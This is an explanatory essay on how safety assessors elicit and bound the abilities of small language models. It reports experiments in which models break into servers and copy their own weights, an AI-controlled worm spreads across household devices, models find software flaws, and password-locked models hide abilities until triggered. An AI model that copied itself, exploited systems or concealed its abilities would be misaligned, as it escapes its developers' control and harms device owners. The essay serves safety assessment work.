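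*Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, in some cases only a few bits from a single example. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters can store only 400 bytes, about as much as 70 words of English. That is too little to hold a whole school subject, so most of what the model needed must already have been there.

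*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) looks for hidden behaviour using the same principle, that a model learns quickly what it can already do. The test is reliable only if the researcher trains the right fraction of the parameters.

Information also helps explain the dispute over reinforcement learning. A right-or-wrong mark carries at most 1 bit, and only when success and failure are equally likely. When 2% of attempts succeed, the average is about 0.14 bits, and when none succeed it is zero. A short training run therefore supplies little information and can do little except bring out abilities the model already has. A million attempts at a 2% success rate could supply up to 140,000 bits, which could be enough to teach the model something new. A curriculum that kept the success rate near one half could supply up to seven times as much.

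The measure does not sharply separate eliciting an ability from teaching one, because the totals form a continuous range with no natural dividing point. They also change with the training method. The measure can also mislead when the missing piece is small. A four-digit code contains about 13 bits, so a model can learn one from a single example even if the code is new to it. If a model has learned all of a dangerous procedure except one temperature, supplying that number is strictly teaching, but it is just as easy as unlocking a latent ability.

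For a safety decision, the effort needed to obtain an ability matters more than whether the ability was latent or newly taught. The distinction is still useful because it helps predict that effort. Teaching a model a new skill requires finding or producing data that contains the skill, which may be difficult. A latent skill, such as knowledge that remains in the weights after unlearning, may take only a few examples to unlock.

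### How to report a failed test

A report that a model cannot write working malware should describe the tests behind that claim. For example, it might state that after fine-tuning on 500 worked solutions, the model solved none of 50 tasks in 100 attempts each, with a code interpreter and at the recommended temperature. It should also specify how long the model could reason, how the assessor recognised a success, and whether the test used the compressed version that people will run on their phones. Another assessor can then judge which methods remain untried.

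The assessor then has to compare this effort with the effort other people might make. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats this as a comparison of labour and skills when the concern is what people could get a model to do. For a model on a company's servers, the assessor may only have to match what a determined user could achieve with prompts and tools. For an open-weight model, the test should also include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, because anyone who downloads the weights can use these methods.

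Redwood Research describes two common approaches to elicitation. Assessors can prompt a version of the model that does not refuse requests and give it a scaffold, and they can reuse that version for many tests. Or they can fine-tune the model for each dangerous task, which takes separate work every time. Neither approach replaces the other. Greenblatt and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model does not show how much it would gain from tools, and their experiments with locked models show that ordinary prompting can miss an ability that one good example would unlock. An assessor with enough resources should also give the fine-tuned model the tools, and report the best result.

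Assessors should also date a negative result, because new elicitation methods, such as Karan and Du's, can appear after a model's release. They should repeat the test when a new method is stronger or requires less effort.

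## Unexpected abilities found in small models

Small models have recently done better than many people expected at finding flaws in software, copying themselves to other computers, and changing people's political views, all of which worry safety assessors. In some cases, the model did only part of a dangerous task and the researchers had already done the rest.

### Finding flaws in software

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but made it available only to selected organisations because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic's main example was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system, that could give an attacker complete control of a machine over the network. Within days, Stanislav Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that far cheaper models could spot the same flaw. Fort founded AISLE, a company that uses AI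 to find and repair software flaws.

Fort copied out the one faulty function, explained where its input comes from, and asked eight models to assess it for security problems. Each model got a single prompt and no tools. The function copies data from a network message into a fixed amount of memory without checking that the data fits. All eight models identified this as a serious flaw. One of them was GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, 3.6 billion of them active.

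The eight models were cheap to use, but most were not small. DeepSeek R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B are slightly above the usual limit for a small model, and GPT-OSS-20b is the only one whose stated size is clearly below it.

### Sensitivity and specificity

After Fort published his results, a reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran each model three times on each version. GPT-OSS-20b reported a vulnerability all six times.

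A test for flaws needs two measures:

sensitivity = flawed pieces of code that the model flags ÷ all flawed pieces

specificity = sound pieces of code that the model clears ÷ all sound pieces

On this function, GPT-OSS-20b had a sensitivity of 3 out of 3 and a specificity of 0 out of 3. A program that labeled every input "vulnerable" would have scored the same. The original experiment measured only sensitivity, so it could not show whether the models could tell flawed code from sound code.

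Specificity matters even more in a large program, where nearly all the code is sound. Suppose 10 of a program's 10,000 functions are flawed, and a model detects flaws with 100% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It will flag the 10 flawed functions and 999 sound ones, so only about one warning in a hundred will be correct.

GPT-OSS-20b did, however, correctly explain what was wrong with the faulty function and estimate how much memory was left, so it was not flagging code blindly. In another of Fort's tests, it recognised that a short Java program was safe, despite looking open to attack, because the program discarded the user's input. Many larger commercial models missed this. Three runs on one function are also very few, since a model that cleared sound code half the time would still fail to clear it three times in a row one time in eight.

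The models did much worse on a second flaw from Anthropic's announcement, a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD. Understanding this flaw requires working out what happens when a counter gets so large that it wraps around to the beginning. Of the models Fort tested, only GPT-OSS-120b, which has 5.1 billion active parameters out of 120 billion, explained the whole problem. GPT-OSS-20b missed the flaw, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure.

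### Searching a whole program

The main objection to Fort's experiment is that he made the task much easier by isolating the function for his models, whereas Mythos had found the flaws by searching whole programs. Some of his prompts also contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider wraparound. When the security company Semgrep gave several models the right files and simply told them to find vulnerabilities, none identified either flaw.

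Fort accepts that his results are an upper bound on what these models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. But he argues that a good scaffold can narrow the search, and that the scaffold matters more than the model. This conclusion suits AISLE, which has built such a system. The company also has relevant experience, which includes finding 15 officially catalogued flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

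In *System Over Model*, Fort tried to answer the objection with a simple scanner that examines every file in a program. For each file, a model first writes a briefing on what the code does and where outside data enters. It then looks for flaws, using prompts that describe common types. Finally, it reviews each suspected flaw over several rounds, searching the rest of the program for evidence, and discards those that seem wrong.

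Fort first tried the scanner on the complete 1,653-line file that contains the FreeBSD flaw. The table compares the results with those for the isolated function.

| Model | Function: flaw found | Function: repaired code cleared | Whole file: flaw found | Whole file: repaired code cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
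| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

With the scanner, GPT-OSS-20b never reported the flaw in the repaired code and missed it only once in the unrepaired code. An assessor who tested the model without a scaffold would have concluded that it raised too many false alarms to be useful. The samples are tiny, though, and the scanner may have reported other flaws in the repaired code.

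Fort then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. He used gpt-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest commercial model, which runs on the company's servers. Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the scanner's own review. Fort used coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 most promising, and several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and the project's security team began investigating another that appears to be about 26 years old. When Fort later gave GPT-OSS-20b the file containing the older bug, the model found the bug in all three runs.

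As evidence that cheap models can help find unknown flaws, the kernel scan is much better than the isolated function. But Fort does not report how many of the hundreds of findings were false, so nobody can calculate the scanner's specificity. The scanner reliably caught only a handful of the flaws AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL.

AISLE had been using a range of models for this work since mid-2025, so its staff were probably less surprised by the result than people who thought that finding such flaws required a model like Mythos. An assessor could have predicted the FreeBSD result, since failing to check the length of incoming data is one of the best-known programming mistakes. Predicting which models would understand the OpenBSD flaw would have been much harder. Failure at simple tasks would not have been a reliable guide either, since Fort found that gpt-5.4-nano could spot decades-old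 kernel bugs but could not reliably produce its answers in a standard data format.

Finding a flaw is only one part of an attack. Fort asked the models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and they gave plausible outlines, but he did not give them tools or have them build a working attack.

### Breaking in and copying themselves

A model replicates itself if it copies its weights and supporting software to another computer and starts a working copy there. Safety researchers worry about this because a developer can't shut down copies it can't find. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, tested whether open-weight models could do this when they first had to break into the other computer (Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026).

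Each model received a single prompt telling it to break into a deliberately vulnerable web server, copy itself there and start the copy. Air and colleagues counted a run as successful if the copy answered requests. The table shows results on the same target and excludes runs in which the model refused. The number after "A" in a model's name is its active parameter count in billions.

| Model | Took full control of the target | Produced a working copy |
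|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 48 (58%) | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 30 of 47 (64%) | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25 of 31 (81%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9 of 25 (36%) | 0 of 25 |

Air and colleagues give a range of 6 to 19% for the 122-billion-parameter model. The 6% comes from later tests, in which copies had to attack further machines with different flaws, so the smaller model's 33% is best compared with the 19%. With this few runs, two equally capable models would differ by 14 percentage points or more over one time in ten. The models also ran in different software, and the smaller one uses all 27 billion parameters for each token, while the larger one uses only 10 billion.

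The results are therefore weak evidence that the smaller model is better at replicating itself, but they clearly show that a model with 27 billion parameters can do it. They also suggest that a model's generation matters as well as its size, since only the newer of the two models with 35 billion parameters ever succeeded.

The 27-billion-parameter model was slightly less successful than the largest model at taking control of the target, but better at copying the weights afterwards. Once it had control, it started a second agent to do the copying in 27 of 28 runs, and all 27 agents copied the weights. The largest model started a copying agent in only 15 of 30 runs, and nine of those agents succeeded. A test of hacking alone would not have shown this difference.

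In another demonstration, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy of itself, which did the same to a server in Finland. The copy in Finland then reached a server in India. The whole process took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each step exploited a different flaw, and no human helped after the initial prompt.

The targets were much easier to break into than most real servers. Each had a single simple flaw and no defences such as intrusion detection, and the login details were stored where the model could find them. The prompt named the target, so the models did not have to search the internet for a vulnerable one. Running the copy also required a data-centre graphics card, which most computers don't have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable targets would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

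This obstacle also affects whether copies can spread. If each copy attacks n machines and succeeds with probability s, it produces on average

new copies per copy = s × n

The number of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy on average. At a success rate of one in three, each copy has to attack more than three suitable machines, and at 6% it has to attack at least 17. A model that usually fails can therefore still spread if it finds enough suitable machines.

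Researchers had anticipated self-replication in general. Air and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing organisation METR all identify it as a key ability in scenarios where people lose control of AI. A year earlier, Pan and colleagues had reported that a 32-billion-parameter model could copy itself 70% of the time when it already had access to the target. But it would have been easy to dismiss the idea that a model this small could break in first. In the same test, Claude Opus 4, one of the leading models of May 2025, succeeded in only 2 of 36 runs, and GPT-5, released that August, failed in all 47. Both had to install Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own.

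The prompt told the models to replicate, so the experiments measured capability. They also gave some information about tendencies, since Qwen3.6-27B refused in 11 of 59 runs. However, its refusals depended on how the researchers described the task, and users can train an open-weight model not to refuse.

Qwen3.6-27B is also the model that PrismML compressed to 3.9 GB to run on a phone. Air and colleagues tested the uncompressed version on a graphics card with 80 GB of memory, so their results don't show how much of the ability survives compression. Anyone assessing the phone version now has a specific reason to test for this ability.

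### Spreading across household devices

Zhou and Freeman (2026) investigated whether AI models could spread across home devices, which are easier to find than servers with powerful graphics cards and many of which are badly secured. They work on an Anthropic team that looks for dangerous uses of AI, and published the study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, for the company on 12 October.

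To test whether cheap hardware could run a useful model, researchers split a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each and had 4 GB of memory (Nolan, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, 2026). The model worked but produced only 0.39 tokens per second, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), so a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes.

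In another experiment, Zhou and Freeman tested whether a small model could set up an AI model on unfamiliar hardware. This is often difficult even for programmers, because each type of device needs different software. A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on 8 of the 9 types they tried. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies of themselves, the success rate on the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. This improvement required no further training, and an assessor who tested only the first copy would miss it.

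The last experiment covered the whole process. The researchers built an isolated network of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices and placed an AI-controlled worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get a model running on each. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete the process. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and, according to the Chinese news report 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, seven in the other.

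GLM-5.2 is a large model. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives its size as 753 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. It was too large to fit on the devices it attacked, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller Llama model on each device. The planning model therefore did not copy itself. The devices also had unlocked network ports, which made them trivial to break into. Freedom Bunker quotes Anthropic as calling this an "upper bound on real-world success".

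As with exact-match scoring, a fairly modest improvement at each step could take small models from rarely completing the process to usually completing it. A model that completes each of four independent steps 70% of the time will complete all four only 24% of the time, but at 90% per step it would succeed 66% of the time.

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and say that small models able to copy their own weights across devices may follow soon after. Even if this extrapolation is right about the test, a small model would still have to break into devices whose owners had not left them open. Zhou and Freeman expect a worm of this kind to spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days, but to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point of control.

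The study has drawn criticism from security experts. Nolan quotes Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, who objects that the researchers' own software launched the models, the prompts told them to spread, and the target machines required no login. His point about the missing login is strong, because gaining access is a large part of what a real worm has to do. The instructions to spread matter less, because the researchers were testing capability and a criminal would give the same instructions.

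Other experts think the threat is real but question its form or timing. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech says self-replicating models are coming. He compares them to Mirai, a worm that took over large numbers of routers and cameras in 2016. Mirai worked on many kinds of device, but people had to adapt it to each new type of processor. Bailey thinks AI could do that work, although he does not find Anthropic's demonstration of this convincing. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, would have expected the danger to become serious around the summer of 2027.

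If a small model does complete the process in the next few months, Anthropic and its critics will have expected it, but a company that puts a small model into a television and tests only how well it recommends films might not have. That company can now learn from Zhou and Freeman's work which separate abilities to test.

### Changing people's minds

Developers can make a small model much more persuasive after pretraining. In December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* in *Science*. They had nearly 77,000 people in Britain each discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, and measured how much each person's agreement with a political statement changed.

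The researchers gave some of the models extra training for persuasion. They also used a reward model, a second model trained on earlier conversations to predict which replies would be most persuasive. The chatbot wrote several replies and the reward model selected one. With this help, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters became about as persuasive as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is almost certainly much larger, though its size is not public. Across the study, such methods raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, while larger model size and tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less.

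Tests of the ordinary Llama model would have underestimated what it could do in this setup. But an assessor who knew about reward models could have predicted an improvement, because searching through several answers also helps small models in mathematics. The data would be harder to obtain, since the researchers needed records of many conversations and of how people's views changed afterwards.

Persuading people was closer to a complete task than spotting a flaw in an isolated function, because the models carried out whole conversations. But the participants had agreed to take part, whereas a political campaign would first have to get people to talk to its chatbot. A change of opinion measured straight after a conversation also may not last or affect how someone votes. The more persuasive models tended to make less accurate claims, so a developer who measured only persuasiveness might not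 notice that a model had become more misleading.

### Where size still matters

Dangerous factual knowledge depends more on a model's size than procedural skill does. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a 2025 study of the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, found that larger models showed more knowledge of dangerous subjects after researchers removed the models' safeguards. This fits the evidence that size limits the facts a model can store more than the procedures it can carry out, such as checking whether data fits into memory.

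Small models can contain a good deal of knowledge about dangerous subjects. Before unlearning, Qwen3-8B answered nearly three-quarters of the WMDP biology questions correctly, so an assessor can't assume that a model with 8 billion parameters lacks the relevant knowledge. But picking the right answer from four options is much easier than planning and carrying out laboratory work, and this score does not show that the model could help someone make a weapon.

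## Unknown unknowns and what testing can exclude

Researchers found most of these abilities by testing for ones they already suspected, such as a small model's ability to find software flaws or copy itself to another computer. An assessor also has to decide what to conclude about abilities that nobody has suspected. Statistics can put an upper bound on how often such abilities are likely to appear in use, and several methods can extend the list of things to test. No method shows that the list is complete, but an assessor can sometimes rule out many abilities at once by showing that the model lacks a skill they all require.

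### Known and unknown unknowns

Donald Rumsfeld, then the US Secretary of Defense, popularized the phrase "unknown unknowns" in 2002, although American aerospace engineers had long complained of "unk-unks" in their projects. In a safety assessment, a known unknown is an unanswered question on the assessor's list, such as whether a model that runs on a phone can write working malware. An unknown unknown is a possibility missing from the list, so nobody has designed a test for it.

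Car makers have a formal version of this distinction. The international standard ISO 21448 deals with accidents in which nothing is broken, for example when a driver-assistance camera works as designed but mistakes a white lorry for the sky. It divides driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Engineers search for area 3 scenarios with test drives and simulations. Finding one moves it to area 2, and redesigning the car to handle it moves it to area 1. The standard allows some scenarios to remain in area 3, but the manufacturer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low. Car makers at least know the car will drive on roads. A language model accepts any text, so its assessor has much less idea where to search.

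In machine learning, "unknown unknown" usually has a narrower meaning. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) defines it as a case where a model is confident but wrong. Its example is a program that detects hate speech on web pages so that advertisers can avoid it. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the program misses 5% of those pages, a reviewer who checks pages at random has to read about 20,000 to find one miss. Reviewers can find errors faster by checking the pages the program is unsure about, but those are known unknowns.

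Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people to search the web for pages that the program would misjudge, with a larger reward the more confident the program was. The program misjudged 27% of the pages people submitted, compared with 9% in a standard check that sampled evenly across confidence levels. For a program that detects adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors people found, the program had been completely confident. At first, the searchers mostly sent in harmless pages that the program had wrongly flagged, because these were easier to find. The researchers had to set a separate task for finding harmful pages that the program had missed.

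Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated part of the search. In their example, a model trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats confidently labels a white dog as a cat. Someone who discovers this error should look at other white dogs. Their algorithm groups similar cases and has a person check a few from each group. It then concentrates on the groups where it has found errors, while still occasionally trying the others. The method works only if errors cluster in ways that the available data can describe. Otherwise, as Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge, no algorithm would do better than blind search.

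In both studies, the researchers knew the task and were looking for unknown errors. The assessor of a general-purpose model may not know which tasks to consider. Clustering can still help, because an assessor who finds one surprising ability can test for similar ones.

### How an assessment misses an ability

Assessors miss some abilities because they do not think to test for them. A company that builds a dictation model, for example, might never ask whether the model can recognise signs of dementia in a speaker's choice of words. To find such an ability, the company would have to test more widely, perhaps by asking people from other fields what they would try. Assessors miss other abilities because the tests for them are too weak to bring them out.

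Finally, the assessor may know about an ability but not foresee where people will use it. Suppose a phone assistant can read the screen aloud, and its developer has tested this thoroughly. If a bank's app later shows one-time security codes on that screen, a thief who can talk to the locked phone may be able to hear them. The developer could not have found this danger by testing the model alone, because the danger also depends on the bank's app. ISO 21448 mainly addresses surprises like this, since engineers usually know what a car can do but not every situation it will meet.

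### What a clean record shows

Suppose an assessor sends a model 300 independent requests and never sees a certain dangerous behaviour. If the behaviour really occurs at a rate p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The usual upper limit, with 95% confidence, is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. For n requests,

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a behavior never appears in n independent test requests, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate at about 3/n. With 300 requests, the limit is about 1%. If people send the model a million requests a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 incidents a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require about 3 million requests in which the behavior never appears.

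The rule also assumes that the test requests are a random sample of the requests people will send. Suppose 2% of requests are in a language the assessor never tried, and the model always misbehaves in that language. The assessor could run 300 clean trials and report an upper limit of 1%, although the true rate is at least 2%. Attackers break the assumption more thoroughly, because they choose their requests deliberately and can keep reusing a single prompt that works.

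Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each request by estimating the probability that it will produce the behaviour, which may be above zero even if the model refused when they tried it. They found that the highest probabilities in a sample grow predictably with sample size. If only one request in n has a probability above Q(n), then −log Q(n) falls as a power of n.

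For example, suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of working, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 10,000. The negative natural logarithm has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with every tenfold increase, the forecast is:

| Number of requests | −ln Q | Chance that the most dangerous request works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
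| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they make a model look safer than it is. Across all their settings, the method made this error in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

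The forecasts depend on the ten highest probabilities in the sample, so chance affects them a good deal. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular text, although a model can give the same instructions in many ways. Like the rule of three, the method requires test requests that resemble real ones. Jones and colleagues suggest taking them from earlier use or a small trial release, but the developer of a model that runs offline on people's phones may have no record of what users ask. The method also covers only behaviours that someone has already named.

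### Estimating what has not turned up

An assessor can learn something about abilities without naming them in advance. Suppose the assessor gives a model 1,000 varied tasks, or probes, and sorts whatever it manages to do into kinds of ability. Many kinds turn up repeatedly, but 40 turn up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next probe will show a new kind is

number of kinds seen once ÷ number of probes = 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4%

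The reason is that exactly 40 of the 1,000 probes showed a kind that none of the other 999 did. The next probe is in much the same position as each of the 1,000, so it has about a 4% chance of showing a new kind. The method goes back to the codebreaker Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good. Ecologists use it to estimate how many species they have yet to observe.

The estimate does not show how many abilities are missing. A 4% chance could come from 400 unseen abilities that each appear once in 10,000 probes, or from 4,000 that each appear once in 100,000. It also does not measure harm. All the missing abilities might be obscure verse forms, or one might be a new way to break into computers. The result depends on how the assessor sorts the abilities, because finer categories, such as counting sonnets and limericks separately, leave more kinds that appear only once. The estimate also applies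 to real use only if the probes resemble it.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied this approach to what language models know. To look further ahead than the next probe, they start from a longer formula. If n₁ kinds have appeared once, n₂ twice and so on, the expected number of new kinds in t times as many further probes is

t × n₁ − t² × n₂ + t³ × n₃ − …

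For one more probe after 1,000, t is 1/1,000, so the first term is 0.04 and the others are tiny. But for 100,000 more probes, t is 100, and one extra kind that happened to appear twice would change the estimate by 10,000. Li and colleagues therefore use a smoothed version that reduces the weight of the later terms.

The researchers asked each of nine models 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems, and checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases. They estimated how many theorems each model would name if they collected a further 100 times as many answers. The table shows some of the results.

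| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 1,035 | 1,331 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 753 | 1,194 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 444 | 1,162 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 |

After 30,000 requests, the Qwen model had produced only an estimated 38% of the theorems it could name. Even very long questioning can therefore miss much of a small model's knowledge.

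However, the totals are not a believable measure of knowledge. If they were, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters would know more than six times as many theorems as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading commercial model when the study appeared. More likely, Claude kept repeating the same famous theorems. The method estimates what more requests of the same kind would elicit, so it can miss things a model knows but rarely produces in response to such requests. Li and colleagues found that clearer instructions and more random sampling raised the totals, although neither adds to what the model knows.

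They also checked the method by hiding part of their data and predicting what it contained. The predictions were accurate for up to three times as many further answers, but the totals depend on a hundredfold extrapolation. Theorems are also unusually easy to count because reference works list them, whereas no such list exists for abilities. A model that can name a theorem may not be able to use it.

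### Asking a model to think of tests

Another way to find overlooked abilities is to have a language model write the tests. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses one model, called the scientist, to propose tasks for another, called the subject. The scientist is given a sample of earlier tasks and writes a new one as a short program, with instructions and a scoring rule. It adjusts the difficulty to the subject's performance and discards tasks that are too similar to existing ones. The subject tries each remaining task several times. A program checks the answers where possible, and a language model judges the rest.

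With OpenAI's GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks for about 10 cents each. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. Human reviewers considered 92% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scores, though these were slightly too generous and less reliable on very difficult tasks. The lower reliability is a problem because unexpected abilities are likely to appear on tasks that people thought too hard for the model.

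The method also works on small models. GPT-4o designed 1,395 new tasks for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and many exposed failures. The model could not rotate a grid of nine numbers, for example, and one logic puzzle sent it into an endless loop.

Even after 5,000 rounds, about 20% of the tasks GPT-4o proposed for itself still counted as new, so the search had clearly not run out. This percentage is not a Good–Turing estimate, because the scientist was deliberately looking for new tasks and did not sample them as users would. Repeated runs produced similar collections of tasks, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that the method is stable. This similarity also means that repeating the search with the same scientist is unlikely to reveal what it tends to overlook.

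Changing the scientist made a large difference. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet designed the tasks for GPT-4o, it came up with 2,873 new ones, including one to invent a language for a species that communicates by echoes. An assessor should therefore use several scientists. The experiments covered only single text exchanges, so they would not have revealed what a phone model can do with a camera, an email account and an internet connection. Lu and colleagues recommend the method as an addition to existing safety tests and do not claim it can replace them.

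### Forecasting an ability before it appears

A developer could prepare better if it could predict an ability before a model had it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, did this by fine-tuning weaker models. A model that can't yet do a task when prompted with a few examples may learn it from fine-tuning, and the more examples it gets, the weaker the model can be. The researchers measured how this threshold moved with the amount of data and fitted the curve

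E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

E is the pretraining loss at which scores begin to rise, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the other letters are constants. They then used the curve to estimate E for a model given only the few examples that fit in a prompt.

Snell and colleagues used snapshots of a model with 3 billion parameters to predict when models with 7 and 13 billion would begin to succeed at a task. The predictions required models trained with about a quarter of the necessary compute for school mathematics and the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and about half for two other tests. Snell and colleagues warn that the predictions may not hold for models trained differently, for instance by distillation, as many small models are. The method also requires a named task and examples to train on, so it cannot predict an ability that no one has thought of.

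In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to predict the side effects of fine-tuning from the training data. They run the data through the original model, record its internal activity at the end of each example, and average the results. They then add a multiple of this average to the model's activity while it answers test questions. If the answers change, the researchers expect fine-tuning to change them in the same direction.

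They tried this on models with 12 to 32 billion parameters, using data that looked harmless but carried a hidden preference, as in the owl experiment. The table shows how often, in per cent, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
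| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The predictions for the panda and the United Kingdom were fairly close. For Reagan, the method got the direction right but greatly underestimated the change, and for New York it predicted an increase when the rate collapsed. Wang and colleagues also report the best result from a range of multipliers, whereas a developer who did not yet know the outcome would have to choose a multiplier in advance.

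Even so, the method gave some warning where a keyword search and a review of the data by GPT-4o detected nothing. On Qwen3-14B, it took between a fifth and about a quarter of the computing time needed for fine-tuning. A company adapting a small model could use it to decide which data to examine more closely. But it would find a preference for Reagan only if someone had thought to ask about favourite leaders. These experiments also used it only to predict tendencies, rather than abilities.

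Some forecasts track a model's internal structure during training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint by Gunner Howe, uses the example of continuing a repeated sequence. This ability combines a previous-token attention head with a second head that finds the matching place earlier in the sequence. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, explains that a network needs at least two layers to combine heads in this way. The previous-token head forms first, so its appearance can serve as an early warning of the ability.

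Howe trained 30 tiny networks that differed only in their random seed. They acquired the ability after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps, and the alarm typically came 975 steps earlier. The drop in training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only about 50 steps of warning. Howe then predicted that in new networks the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The prediction was correct for all ten networks of a different width and for nine of ten trained on a different artificial language.

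The rule also failed in two cases. When Howe halved the learning rate, the interval more than doubled, so a fixed number of steps no longer worked. A proportional rule did better. The ability appeared at about 1.19 times the alarm step, so after an alarm at step 5,000 it would be expected around step 5,950. Howe also designed a language in which the previous-token head was useful in its own right, and the alarm went off in all ten networks that could not acquire the full ability. Requiring an early improvement in the model's copying in addition to the alarm removed these false positives.

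An assessor can use such a forecast only for a named ability whose mechanism researchers already understand, and they don't yet understand the mechanisms behind writing malware or persuading voters. The assessor also needs access to the model during training to observe its attention heads forming, which a phone maker that downloads a finished model doesn't have.

### Can testing exclude abilities nobody has listed?

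There is a simple argument that testing cannot rule out every unanticipated capability. Any test uses a limited number of prompts under a limited range of conditions, so a model could pass every test and still have a further ability that only some other prompt would reveal. The password-locked models show that such models can exist, because they imitated a much weaker model until the prompt contained the password. Adding tests makes an undetected ability less likely but does not rule it out.

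This argument is sound, but it does not mean that an assessor can exclude only the abilities on the list. Nobody has to test a pocket calculator for malware, fraud or bomb-making, because it can't produce text. The same reasoning can apply to a language model:

1. Every ability in a certain class requires some skill or resource X.
2. The model lacks X, even with the tools and help its users could give it.
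3. The model therefore lacks every ability in that class, including those nobody has named.

The conclusion follows, so the dispute is about whether the first two claims are true in a given case.

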